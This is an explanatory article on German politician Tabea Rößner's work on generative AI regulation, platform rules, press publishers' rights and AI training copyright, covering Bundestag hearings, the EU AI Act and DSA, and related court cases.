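# Tabea Rößner on generative AI, deepfakes, disinformation and journalism

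## Who is Tabea Rößner, and in what roles did she speak about generative AI?

Tabea Rößner, born in the Westphalian town of Sassenberg in December 1966, is a German Green politician and a journalist by profession. She sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2009 to 2025. In her last term she chaired its Digital Committee (Ausschuss für Digitales), which led the Bundestag's work on the EU's AI Act. She held that post when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and members of parliament had to form a view of it.

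ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Such systems usually run on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can support many different applications. The two terms overlap, but in 2023 lawmakers were starting to attach different duties to them. *Antworten zu dem Fragenkatalog* (Helberger, 2023), written evidence for Rößner's committee, described developers of generative AI as a subcategory with extra obligations, including openness about the copyrighted works in their training data. A deepfake is an image, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that falsely appears to show real people or events. The term does not cover false text such as a court ruling invented by a chatbot, though that may mislead people just as badly.

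### From the newsroom to the Digital Committee

Rößner joined the Greens in 1986 and studied musicology, art history and media studies in Cologne and Frankfurt. From 1991 until 2009 she worked as a freelance journalist for Hesse's public broadcaster Hessischer Rundfunk, the commercial channel RTL and the national public broadcaster ZDF in Mainz. According to *Tabea Rößner*, her 2017 speaker biography for the Berlin digital conference re:publica, she last worked at ZDF as a duty editor, planning coverage and giving pieces their final check.

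In the Bundestag, she continued to work on media. She sat on the Committee on Cultural Affairs and Media until 2017 and was her parliamentary group's rapporteur on public broadcasting. She then moved to the Committee on Legal Affairs and Consumer Protection, and became chair of the Digital Committee after the 2021 election. She kept working on consumer protection as chair. When her office advertised for a research assistant in November 2023, Rößner (2023), in *Stellenausschreibung*, named digital consumer protection as the focus of the job. She came to AI through journalism, copyright and consumer law rather than computing, though she had already joined the board of trustees of a German-Israeli forum on AI in health care in 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released.

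In July 2024 Rößner announced that she would not stand again. She left the Bundestag in 2025 but remained a substitute member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe until 22 June 2025, according to PACE's *Ms Tabea RÖSSNER*. *Der Hausbesuch*, a portrait by Treblin (2026) in the Berlin daily taz, describes her at home in Mainz in December 2026. She had planned to travel, garden and enjoy herself, but things turned out differently, and a photo caption mentions an illness. It is unclear whether she still comments on AI in public. Rebecca Lenhard, a member of the Bundestag since March 2025, now covers AI as the Greens' digital policy spokesperson, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Rebecca Lenhard*.

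### Press publishers, public money and platforms

Ten years before ChatGPT, Rößner was already arguing about whether a technology company should pay when its search engine uses newspaper articles. In 2012 and 2013, the government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to create a new right for press publishers, the Leistungsschutzrecht. For a year after publication, publishers alone would decide who could make their articles available online for commercial purposes, and search engines and news aggregators would need a licence.

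Rößner was the first signatory of the Greens' motion against it. In *Entschließungsantrag*, Rößner, von Notz and colleagues (2013) accepted that the press was in trouble but disputed the cause. Daily newspapers' advertising revenue had fallen from about €6.6 billion in 2000 to €3.5 billion in 2011. They argued that search engines led readers to publishers' products rather than taking them over, since between 30 and 60 per cent of visits to publishers' sites came that way. A search company that did not want to pay could drop the publishers from its index, and they would then lose visitors and still more advertising. Small publishers without a legal department would find it hardest to negotiate licences, so a few big titles might end up with more opinion power (Meinungsmacht), the term in German media law for the ability to sway public opinion. They added that any publisher who objected to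 search engines could already block them with a line of code.

Much of this was prediction, and the motion described some of it as a fear. The Greens also objected that the bill gave publishers an exclusive right of a kind that it denied to the journalists who had written the articles, which they thought was incompatible with equal treatment. This objection did not depend on how the search companies would behave.

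The Bundestag passed the law anyway on 1 March 2013, and it took effect that August. In July 2014 Rößner led a written inquiry to the next government, *Verschärfung und Evaluation des 2013 eingeführten Leistungsschutzrechtes für Presseverlage* (Rößner, von Notz and colleagues, 2014). By March 2015 she was also a sponsor of a joint bill with the Left party to repeal the right. The Legal Affairs Committee held a hearing on the bill, but it did not become law. The EU's Court of Justice put an end to the German right in September 2019 because the government had failed to notify the draft to the European Commission, although by then the EU had adopted a press publishers' right of its own. The Greens had warned of a different conflict with EU law, as they thought the German right would impose a general duty on online services to monitor content.

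Instead of licences, the same motion proposed foundations or funds to support expensive investigations, local online reporting and training for journalists and bloggers. Rößner and her colleagues ruled out direct subsidies like those in France, Austria, Sweden or Italy, because the German constitution requires the state to keep its distance from the media. They thought indirect support was possible as long as an independent body distributed the money. They also wanted better data on the press. The government had stopped collecting press statistics in 1996, and they complained that by 2013 nobody could say how many German daily newspapers had their own newsroom.

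Rößner set out her views on the big platforms most fully in *Kein Geld verdienen mit rechtswidrigen Inhalten!* (2024), an interview in MedienWirtschaft. It took place in early 2024, after ChatGPT's release, but many of the demands in it are much older. She was responding to proposals by the media scholar Martin Andree and the law professor Karl-Nikolaus Peifer, both at the University of Cologne. She agreed that nobody should earn money from illegal content, but not that the law must treat platforms as media to hold them to account. A platform with the editorial responsibility of a newspaper would have to check every post, which she called "ziemlich illusorisch" (rather illusory). This view may reflect her earlier work as a duty editor. She preferred to keep the existing principle, under which a platform must act once notified of illegal content, and combine it with stricter duties of care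 and proper supervision.

Rößner thought it sensible in principle to break up the largest companies, for example by separating YouTube's infrastructure from its content business, but she questioned who would then pay for the infrastructure. If content providers had to, she feared for net neutrality and smaller services. She also thought a complete ban on microtargeting, which is advertising aimed at people based on their personal data, was a step in the right direction, but noted that it had not won a majority at EU level.

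### Who makes the rules

Andree and Peifer had also designed a new digital regulator. Rößner replied that Germany could probably create it only by amending the constitution, and that she saw no willingness in Berlin or the states to reopen the question of powers. Her reply fairly describes how Germany divides responsibilities between the federal government and the states.

The sixteen states (Länder) make most media law, regulating broadcasting, the press and much of online media, largely through treaties among themselves. Their media authorities supervise private broadcasters. The states also set the rules on media concentration, which are meant to limit power over public opinion. The federal parliament makes copyright, criminal and competition law, so a media merger can fall under both state and federal rules. When the publisher Springer wanted to merge with the television group ProSiebenSat.1,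 both the Federal Cartel Office and the responsible state media authority refused to approve it. According to Rößner in MedienWirtschaft, the administrative courts then interpreted the media rules so narrowly that it was almost impossible to imagine a merger they would still prevent. She said people had been asking for years for a reform that would cover platforms, but no progress had been made.

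The EU stands above both levels. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online services and puts the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Its AI Act, which was still under negotiation in May 2023, regulates AI systems and the models behind them. Both are regulations, so they apply directly in Germany and the Bundestag cannot rewrite them. While an EU law is being negotiated, the Bundestag can give the federal government an opinion on what position to take, and the government must take it into account. Once the law is adopted, the Bundestag can decide which German authority enforces the rules and with what powers. The Digital Committee worked on these enforcement questions for the DSA, and on 21 February 2024 Rößner chaired a hearing on the government's bill to implement it. The hearing's agenda is at the start of the Deutscher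 Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2024).

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2021), a foundation close to the Greens, wrote that the German states, the federal government and the EU were all tightening the rules for platforms because they agreed that the companies were failing in their responsibility to democratic debate. It added that legislators found it hard to say what the companies should do instead, and gave the 2017 federal law on illegal content in social networks as its main example.

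Suppose someone circulates a deepfake of a candidate a week before an election. Federal law determines whether this is a crime. The DSA determines what a very large platform must do about it, and a general duty to label the video as AI-made falls under the AI Act. If a private television channel broadcasts it, the state media authority is responsible. A member of the Bundestag who calls for action on deepfakes may be asking for something her own parliament can enact, or for something it can only request from others.

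### Chair, group member and politician in her own name

A committee chair has limited power. Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, she prepares, convenes and runs the meetings and carries out the committee's decisions. She sets the agenda unless the committee has already done so. She has one vote, like every other member, with no casting vote in a tie, and she cannot stop a bill that the majority wants.

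In the 2013 dispute over the press publishers' right, for example, the Legal Affairs Committee was chaired by Siegfried Kauder, a Christian Democrat whose own side had introduced the bill. The week before the final vote, he called it an "Eiertanz" (roughly, an awkward dance around the issue) and objected that the government had not submitted it to Brussels, an omission that later caused the law to fail. The Green politician Volker Beck quoted these criticisms in the plenary (Deutscher Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 17/226*, 2013). Kauder's objections made no difference. The opposition asked his committee for another hearing because the coalition had just changed the text, but the coalition majority refused (Beckedahl, *Junge Abgeordnete der Koalition gegen Leistungsschutzrecht*, 2013). When a coalition speaker told the plenary that the earlier hearing had been enough, Rößner, then an ordinary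 opposition member, called out that the new draft had not existed at the time.

In a meeting, a chair speaks for the whole committee, even if she voices strong opinions elsewhere or has a stake in the business at hand. Renate Künast, for example, chaired the 2015 hearing on repealing the publishers' right, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 44. Sitzung* (2015) lists her both as chair and, with Rößner, as a sponsor of the bill. When Rößner opened a session, introduced a witness or cut off a speaker who had run out of time, a chair from any other party would have used much the same words. On 29 January 2025, a few weeks before a federal election, she chaired a meeting on enforcing the DSA and protecting elections from disinformation, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025). Her role there is good evidence that the committee took up the subject,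 but it doesn't show what she thought should be done about it.

Her questions for the Greens need more careful interpretation. At a public hearing the parliamentary groups take turns to question the experts, and a chair can take her own group's turn. Rößner did so at the hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) lists her both as chair and among the Green members. A question shows what she or her group considered worth asking, and it may hint at a view. But members also ask questions to get a useful sentence into the record, to test a claim they doubt, or because they do not know the answer. The same applies to written inquiries to the government, such as the one of 2014. A motion such as that of February 2013 is stronger evidence of her views, because its signatories ask the Bundestag to adopt what it contains, although its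 text had to be acceptable to the whole group.

The remaining statements are those Rößner made in her own name, in interviews, speeches and signed articles. A clear example is *DSA, DSC & Trusted Flagger* (Rößner, 2024), a plea for democratic debate in a law journal. It begins with a 2,500-year-old inscription from the city of Teos, a furious attack on a woman called Eunomie, from which Rößner concludes that we have a responsibility to do better today. She answered for the contents of the texts she signed, but she may not have drafted every line. In 2023 her office was looking for an assistant to prepare speeches, press releases and signed articles.

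Generative AI came up once in Rößner's interview with MedienWirtschaft, when the interviewer, Lukas Erbrich, cited generative models as an example of a market that changes too fast for ordinary legislation. He asked about Andree's idea of a task force that could issue provisional rules. Rößner did not comment on generative AI itself in her answer, but she thought the task force idea difficult. She replied that an authority may not make quasi-laws, and that even provisional decisions in individual cases would need a statute that sets their limits, for instance for situations of acute danger.

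## What did she ask about regulating generative AI in the Bundestag's hearings?

Rößner chaired the two-hour hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023 and also asked the Greens' questions. Two of the eight experts came from companies. Jonas Andrulis ran Aleph Alpha, a German developer of foundation models, and Rasmus Rothe was a co-founder of the AI company Merantix and chair of the German AI industry's association, the KI-Bundesverband. Of the five professors, Philipp Hacker, Natali Helberger and Sandra Wachter work on law and regulation, Doris Weßels on business computing and Christian Kellermann on AI and employment. The eighth expert, Catelijne Muller, was co-founder and president of the organisation ALLAI. The federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, and the vice-president of the Federal Office for Information Security, Gerhard Schabhüser, also took part.

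According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), each parliamentary group had five minutes in the first round and three in the second, including the experts' answers. Rößner therefore had about eight minutes in all for her group. She asked several questions at once and had little chance to follow up when an expert answered only some of them.

The groups had also agreed on a list of 18 written questions, the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog Öffentliche Anhörung „Generative Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2023), dated 2 May. It does not identify who contributed which question, so none can be attributed to Rößner herself. In question 5, the groups asked whether the AI Act's method of sorting systems by risk suited generative AI, or whether lawmakers needed an analysis of systemic risks like the one in the DSA. Rößner pursued a similar idea at the hearing, but it was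 already on the shared list, and Helberger had recommended it again in her opening remarks that afternoon.

### The opening statement

As chair, Rößner opened with a short speech. She said lawmakers had to encourage innovation and new business models in Europe, partly to keep up internationally, while also getting the risks under control. The concerns she listed were fundamental rights, the rule of law, trustworthy products, consumer protection, data protection and security. She said weighing these aims should lead to clear rules that gave companies legal certainty and protected the people affected.

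She said that, in the best case, this would create a regulated market for trustworthy AI, "Generative KI 'Made in Europe'". This guiding idea could stand for fair rules, careful and non-discriminatory handling of sensitive data, high standards of transparency and consumer protection, and effective supervision. She did not say how strict these rules should be, and members of most parties could have agreed with her.

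Rößner said that two committees of the European Parliament had voted on 11 May for additional duties for generative foundation models, including a duty to disclose that AI had produced certain content. The member states had proposed their own rules and would soon negotiate with Parliament. She warned against looking at the AI Act alone. Lawmakers should also consider copyright, data protection, media law and the planned EU directive on AI liability, and make sure that all these rules fitted together.

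Andrulis, who spoke next, objected that the latest draft of the AI Act contained copyright rules. He later asked for one set of rules each for copyright, data protection and AI. Separate laws can still be consistent with each other. The liability directive, which was on Rößner's list, was never adopted. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

Rößner ended by quoting a Konstantin Wecker song about people being bred for intelligence but not for humanity. She then asked the experts what it would mean if computer programs wrote our emails, ran disinformation campaigns or recommended medical treatment.

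### Could the rules for platforms serve as a model?

Rößner addressed her first questions to Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam. She began with Andrulis and Rothe's worry that too much regulation would hurt small providers. Helberger had named the DSA as a model, so Rößner asked how the AI Act could adopt the DSA's graduated duties for foundation models. She also asked whether it was worth copying the DSA's thresholds, such as 45 million users in the EU.

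Her second question concerned Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which had used OpenAI's technology since February 2023. In April the Commission had put Bing on its list of very large services under the DSA, so Microsoft had to assess the risks that Bing posed to society. Rößner asked whether Helberger expected these assessments to provide insights into the social effects of foundation models such as those behind ChatGPT. If so, she added, the same would apply whenever another very large platform adopted such a model. The DSA might therefore already require some of the scrutiny that the AI Act was still years from providing.

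Helberger gave a qualified yes to both questions. She was worried about both over-regulation and under-regulation, and she wanted companies to assess risks continuously so that regulators could learn from the results. She did not comment on the figure of 45 million, but she agreed that there were good reasons to treat very large providers differently from smaller ones, although the smaller ones should still bear some responsibility.

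That figure, about a tenth of the EU's population, is harder to apply to a foundation model than to a platform. A platform can count its visitors, but the developer of a foundation model often sells access to other companies, which build products on it. The developer would need user figures from all of these companies and would have to avoid double-counting people who use several of the products. A threshold based on users also takes effect only once a model is popular, whereas Helberger wanted monitoring both during development and after release.

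Helberger expected an annual risk analysis of Bing and hoped it would point to future risks from AI in search engines and social media. But companies could use foundation models in many other settings, and she did not think society could rely entirely on Microsoft and Google to assess the risks. She had argued in her opening remarks that commercial providers should not alone define which risks were foreseeable. Independent experts, researchers and civil society needed to examine the models too, yet OpenAI, Midjourney and Anthropic largely prohibited data scraping and reverse engineering in their terms of use. Helberger thought this held back both independent audits and competition.

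Rößner used the rest of her five minutes to ask about opinion power. In the second round she asked Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), three questions, on disinformation, copyright and carbon emissions. On emissions, she asked whether the European Parliament's proposals on AI's footprint were promising or fell short. Hacker thought they went in the right direction but not far enough, and called for sustainability impact assessments and much more transparency. The final AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, but they only have to give this information to the authorities on request and need not publish it.

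### The dispute over small companies

Andrulis and Rothe had two complaints, and graduated duties would resolve only one of them. The first was about the cost of compliance. "Wir sind kein Microsoft" (we are no Microsoft), Andrulis said of his company, adding that every new requirement took up the time of the few people who could develop the technology. Rothe argued that the big American cloud companies could pay hundreds of lawyers to comply, so regulation would help them win even more of the market. Hacker explained that part of the cost of compliance is fixed and so weighs more heavily on a small company, and he feared that the rules would leave the market to Google and Microsoft.

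This argument is plausible, but the hearing produced no estimate of the cost. When Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the Free Democrats asked for a figure, Rothe replied that nobody knew exactly because the requirements kept changing. He thought the uncertainty itself did more damage, since even European investors preferred to invest in American AI companies. He mentioned an AI event in New York the day before where people had smiled at the EU's plans, though by his account everyone there had also said that AI needed regulation. Both men spoke for companies that the rules would affect. They may still be right, but their evidence was mostly anecdotal.

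The second complaint was about responsibility. Andrulis said that Aleph Alpha could neither foresee nor control what its customers did with its models. He compared the draft to a law that held computer manufacturers responsible for the nasty letters people might write on their machines. Lighter duties for small developers would not resolve this complaint, because large developers cannot foresee every use either. Hacker proposed setting a few minimum standards for all models and otherwise regulating particular uses, such as medicine or recruitment. Rothe preferred self-certification and private testing bodies, which could adapt faster than legislation.

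Muller and Wachter both thought that developers should bear responsibility for the models themselves. Muller pointed out that OpenAI itself had described many of GPT-4's risks. She said a model that tends to invent things is not well suited to medical diagnosis. She answered claims that the requirements were technically impossible by saying that if nobody could build a car with brakes, we would give up the car, not the brakes. She added that society could wait for a tool that most people had not heard of three months earlier. Later she also called for outside bodies to assess high-risk systems, whereas the draft mostly relied on companies' own assessments.

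Wachter compared a foundation model to clay. The supplier must make sure the clay is not poisonous, the potter decides whether to make a vase or an ashtray, and the buyer can still throw the vase at somebody's head. She wanted each of them to be liable for the decisions they control. This answers Andrulis's computer analogy well, because a bias in the training data is already in the model when the customer receives it. Neither Wachter nor Muller dealt with the problem of fixed costs, but Helberger partly did in her reply to Rößner, where she supported different duties for large and small providers.

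### The sessions of November 2023 and May 2024

Rößner returned to AI regulation in two later sessions but said little about generative AI in either. On 15 November 2023 the committee discussed the AI Safety Summit that the British government had hosted two weeks earlier. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Rößner again spoke for the Greens. She asked how the many international forums on AI could be brought together and how the discussion about open-source AI was continuing after the summit. She said there was great concern that proprietary systems would benefit and that openness and security would suffer. She did not mention generative AI by name, but the open-source question also applies to generative models, since some developers publish theirs and others keep them secret.

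On 15 May 2024, after the European Parliament had passed the AI Act, the committee held a hearing on how Germany should apply it. In her opening statement, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), Rößner explained that the duties for general-purpose AI would apply one year after the Act came into force. A new AI Office within the Commission would supervise the models. She asked about German authorities, an advisory board and test environments for companies. She did not return to the idea of a user threshold, on which the EU's negotiators had already made their own decision.

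### How the AI Act grades models

The AI Act does set graduated duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models", a category that covers most foundation models. They must draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

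The dividing line between the two levels is the amount of computation used to train a model, not 45 million users. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Developers know this figure before release, so they can tell whether the presumption applies before anyone uses the model. But the figure is only a rough guide to what a model can do and does not measure how many people use it, so the Commission can also place models below the line in the stricter group. It can consider, among other criteria, the number of registered end users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use the model.

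The EU adopted the principle Rößner had asked about and Helberger had supported, but with a different measure. There is no sign that their exchange influenced the outcome. The Act helps small companies less directly than the DSA does, because a start-up that trains a large enough model has the same additional duties as Google. In practice, the cost of so much computing power keeps most small companies below the threshold. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, on the timetable Rößner described.

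### Bing, ChatGPT and the DSA

Rößner's question about Bing became a practical one in March 2024, when the Commission used the DSA to ask Microsoft and other companies how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI, including invented answers and deepfakes. In May it said Microsoft had not supplied all the documents it had requested on Bing's AI functions, and threatened a fine. The DSA therefore let regulators ask about generative AI more than a year before the AI Act's duties for models applied. But regulators still depended on Microsoft for the information, much as Helberger had warned.

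The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, now link it to the Digital Services Act (DSA). If a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model, the DSA's risk assessment comes first. The AI Act presumes that the company has met its corresponding duties for the model unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

ChatGPT itself is harder to classify, because the DSA was written for services that store, distribute or find other people's content, while a chatbot mainly produces its own. However, OpenAI added a web search function in 2024 and now publishes the function's user figures, as the DSA requires of search engines. The function averaged about 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to the end of March 2025, just below the threshold, and about 120.4 million in the following six months.

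A service that passes the threshold takes on the strictest duties only after the Commission designates it. In October 2025 the Commission said it was examining OpenAI's figures, and by the end of that year it had not designated ChatGPT. It also had to decide whether a designation would cover the whole chatbot or only its search function. A designation limited to search would not require OpenAI to assess the risks of many other uses of ChatGPT under the DSA.

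## What did she see at stake for journalism and copyright?

At the hearing of 24 May 2023, Rößner asked Helberger whether AI in the media needed rules beyond the DSA's risk assessments. She suggested that such rules could go in the European Media Freedom Act, which the EU was then negotiating, and in the law on media concentration. She ended with a more basic question, which the Bundestag recorded as "Können Foundation-Modelle Meinungsmacht entwickeln?" (can foundation models develop opinion power?).

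### Who would hold the power?

German law treats power over public opinion as a danger even if nobody has abused it, but the rules date from the television era. Under the states' media treaty, regulators presume that a company dominates public opinion once its channels draw 30 per cent of all viewing over a year. A chatbot has no viewing figures, so this test doesn't cover it, even if many people ask it about politics.

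Helberger answered that foundation models exercise no opinion power, although their providers might. She disliked talk of AI as an alien force, because large companies were behind the models and were joining up with large search engines. She thought such ties should be monitored under media concentration law, especially those between big models and big social networks. But she would be very careful about regulating the media sector and did not think the Media Freedom Act was the right place to address the issue.

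The distinction is useful because a law can impose duties on a company but not on software. It clarifies who should be responsible for the power more than how the power arises. If one model answers political questions for tens of millions of people, its selection of facts and sources reaches all of them, even if nobody at the company meant to influence anyone. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and thousands of services build on it.

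In her written evidence, Helberger had described the economic side of the problem. Search engines list links to many publishers, whereas a chatbot may give users "the one" perfect answer, and she feared for media diversity if people stopped searching. She also expected a wider gap between media companies that could build their own models and small local or regional ones that could not. Content farms could use AI to crowd out serious reporting in the competition for attention. She worried most that there would be more synthetic text and weaker newsrooms to check it.

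Survey figures support her concern about search more than the idea that chatbots are a dominant news source. In its 2025 survey of 48 markets, the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford found that 7 per cent of people used AI chatbots for news each week, and 15 per cent of those under 25. These shares have probably risen since, given how fast ChatGPT's search function gained users in the EU that year. AI summaries in ordinary search engines already reached far more people. In the institute's second 2025 survey, of six countries, 54 per cent said they had seen one in the past week, and only about a third of those said they often or always clicked on the links.

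Publishers have since had fewer visitors from Google, especially publishers of service and lifestyle articles. They are also less able to absorb the loss than they once were. Metzger (2025), in *Journalismus in der Krise*, notes that digital subscriptions have made up for part of the fall in circulation, but nothing has replaced the lost advertising revenue.

The EU adopted the Media Freedom Act in 2024 without special rules for foundation models, as Helberger had advised. The Act mentions AI in one place. Very large platforms must warn recognised media outlets before taking down their content, and to qualify for this warning, an outlet must declare that it publishes no AI-generated content without human review. Since August 2025 the Act has also required member states to assess how media mergers affect pluralism, including mergers that involve online platforms offering access to media content.

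This would help if a model developer merged with a social network. But Microsoft and OpenAI, the pair Helberger and Rößner had in mind, never merged. Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI and built its technology into Bing by agreement. Germany's Federal Cartel Office examined the partnership in 2023 and decided that merger control did not apply, because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany. Helberger had spoken of cooperation as well as mergers, but the rules still deal mainly with mergers.

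### A veto that machines can read

In the second round, Rößner said copyright had suddenly come back into focus and that many people were pointing to the "Vetorecht" (veto right) in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. She asked Hacker whether this opt-out applied to AI models and was practicable, or what else lawmakers had to do to improve rightsholders' position. The last part of her question suggests she thought rightsholders might need more help.

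Normally, anyone who wants to copy a protected work needs the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and correlations. Companies may copy works for this purpose, even for profit, as long as they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not objected. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act contains the same exception. Under that section, companies must delete the copies once they no longer need them, and an objection to the use of online works is valid only if it is machine-readable. Scientific research has a separate exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of.

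Niklas Maamar explained the effect to members of parliament in April 2023. He said that the user of a work no longer has to seek permission, and that the author has to act to prevent the use. If authors do nothing, companies may train on their work without paying. His talk was printed in *IU Mag #7 Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), the magazine of Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of authors' organisations.

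Hacker seemed to assume, without discussing it, that the veto applied to AI models. He said that some rightsholders did not know about the veto and that there was no standard way to exercise it. Even a company willing to respect every objection, he said, could not check 20 million items by hand for a veto in a metatag. When Petra Sitte of the Left party returned to the subject, Hacker said the Commission should quickly create a standard that people without technical skills could use. Sitte also asked what should happen to models trained before such a standard existed. Hacker called this very complicated and did not propose an answer.

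The missing standard was inconvenient for developers but worse for authors, because section 44b lets developers use a work if the author's objection is not machine-readable.

Suppose a regional newspaper wants to appear in search results but keep its articles out of AI training. Its web team edits robots.txt, a text file that websites have used since 1994 to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, where they may not go. The team adds one entry for GPTBot, which gathers training material for OpenAI, and another for Google-Extended, which covers the training of Google's Gemini models. Both entries bar the whole site. The team doesn't block Google's search crawler, so readers can still find the articles. A developer's software can now check one file instead of thousands of pages.

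Even so, the file only partly keeps the newspaper's articles out of AI systems. It lists individual crawlers, so a new company's crawler will not be on it. It does not cover copies that a news portal publishes under licence, or remove anything from existing models. A freelance journalist who wrote one of the articles cannot edit the file, though she may still hold rights in the text. When Google introduced AI summaries, it used its ordinary search crawler for them, so publishers could keep their articles out only by restricting how they appeared in search.

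Rößner and her colleagues had pointed publishers to the same technique in 2013. But search engines sent readers to publishers, and AI training does not. Rößner asked whether the veto was workable, which at least left open whether that technique would still be enough.

### What the courts have decided

The AI Act largely settled the first half of her copyright question in 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting objections under Article 4, which would make little sense if the exception did not apply to training. Courts still have to decide the details, some of which matter a great deal to publishers.

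One German case concerns copying done before training. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg that had copied one of his pictures while compiling a free dataset. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the dataset contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The picture agency's website had prohibited automated programs, but only in an ordinary sentence in its terms of use.

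The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception. It was inclined to consider such a sentence machine-readable because modern software can understand it. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION, but found that the sentence was not machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The Federal Court of Justice scheduled its hearing for 3 September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported, and is due to rule on 17 December. If it agrees with the Higher Regional Court on machine-readability, publishers who relied on their terms of use around 2021 probably had no valid veto.

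The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI on different grounds, because ChatGPT repeated song lyrics almost word for word when given simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I concluded that the model itself contained the lyrics and that this was an unlawful copy. The exception did not cover this, because it permits copying for analysis but not the lasting storage of a work in a model. On this reasoning, an author can win without using the veto. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

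On that day the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. The case concerned six hits, and Suno admitted using one of them, "Forever Young", during development. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported that Suno had to pay damages. *KI-Urteil* more cautiously reported that the court had ordered Suno to disclose information about its profits, that payments were not finally settled and that the ruling could be appealed.

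Even if these rulings survive on appeal, journalists would gain less from them than songwriters would. Models are most likely to memorise texts that occur many times in their training data. The words of a hit song are on many websites, but a report on a town council meeting may be on only one. Copyright also protects a reporter's wording but not the facts, so a chatbot may be able to pass on the results of weeks of research in different words.

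A case at the EU's Court of Justice comes closer to this problem. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google, alleging that Gemini used its news articles in training and in answers to users. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Such opinions are not binding, but the judges often follow them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible. He saw no evidence that the publisher's articles had been in the training data, and he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the EU's press publishers' right covers.

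Szpunar added that Article 4 normally allows training on protected works, provided developers don't gather them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. But he saw limits when a chatbot fetches press articles live and retells them. If the court follows him, the European successor to the right that Rößner opposed in 2013 will earn publishers nothing from training, though it may still help them against chatbots that retell the news. The veto would then be their main means of bargaining over training, so it would matter more whether it works.

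### The EU's code of practice

Part of the standard that Hacker wanted now exists. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its copyright chapter, signatories promise to have their crawlers obey robots.txt and to respect other widely used machine-readable objections. They also agree not to bypass paywalls, to avoid known piracy sites, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

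The newspaper in the example can therefore hold several large developers to a public promise. The code offers less protection for an article or photograph once it appears outside its original website. In December 2025 the Commission began a consultation on which further formats developers should recognise.

It is also hard to check whether a developer has kept its word. The AI Act requires a summary of training data, but under the AI Office's template, large developers need to list only the top 10 per cent of the websites they collected from, measured by the amount of content. A small local paper may therefore never appear. In a statement published by Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), Hanna Möllers of the journalists' union DJV said the AI Office was giving creators "stones instead of bread". Helberger had already written in 2023 that even if rightsholders learned that a model had been trained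 on their work, they would still have to sue and supply the proof, which puts those with little money at a disadvantage.

### AI in newsrooms and pay for authors

Rößner seems to have published little under her own name about AI's effects on journalism and copyright. Web searches found no article or interview from 2023 onwards in which she set out how newsrooms should use AI or how authors should be paid when their work is used to train it, although she may have discussed these issues in plenary debates or the trade press. The groups' shared list of questions for the May hearing covered appropriate pay for journalists, artists and other creators, but Rößner did not raise pay in her own questions.

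Her record from 2013 is more informative, because the Greens objected that year to a right for publishers alone. Germany's version of the later EU right partly meets this objection, since journalists must receive at least a third of what publishers earn from it. But if AI training falls outside the right, as Szpunar believes, this guaranteed share does not apply to training either.

Some publishers instead earn money from AI through private contracts. Axel Springer, for example, reached an agreement with OpenAI in December 2023. Solmecke (2026) points out in *KI-Training, Chatbots und Web-Crawling* that developers have a reason to pay because they need a steady supply of current, well-written and fact-checked texts. The Greens' old concern that small publishers without lawyers would struggle to negotiate also applies to such contracts.

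Maamar proposed extending robots.txt so that authors could forbid AI training, allow it or allow it for a fee. Collecting societies would distribute the money at standard rates. He conceded that this would not give authors a lasting share of what AI companies earn and would apply only in the EU. The authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht wants to go further. In *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), written for the Bundestag's culture committee, it called for an opt-in, which would again require developers to ask permission first.

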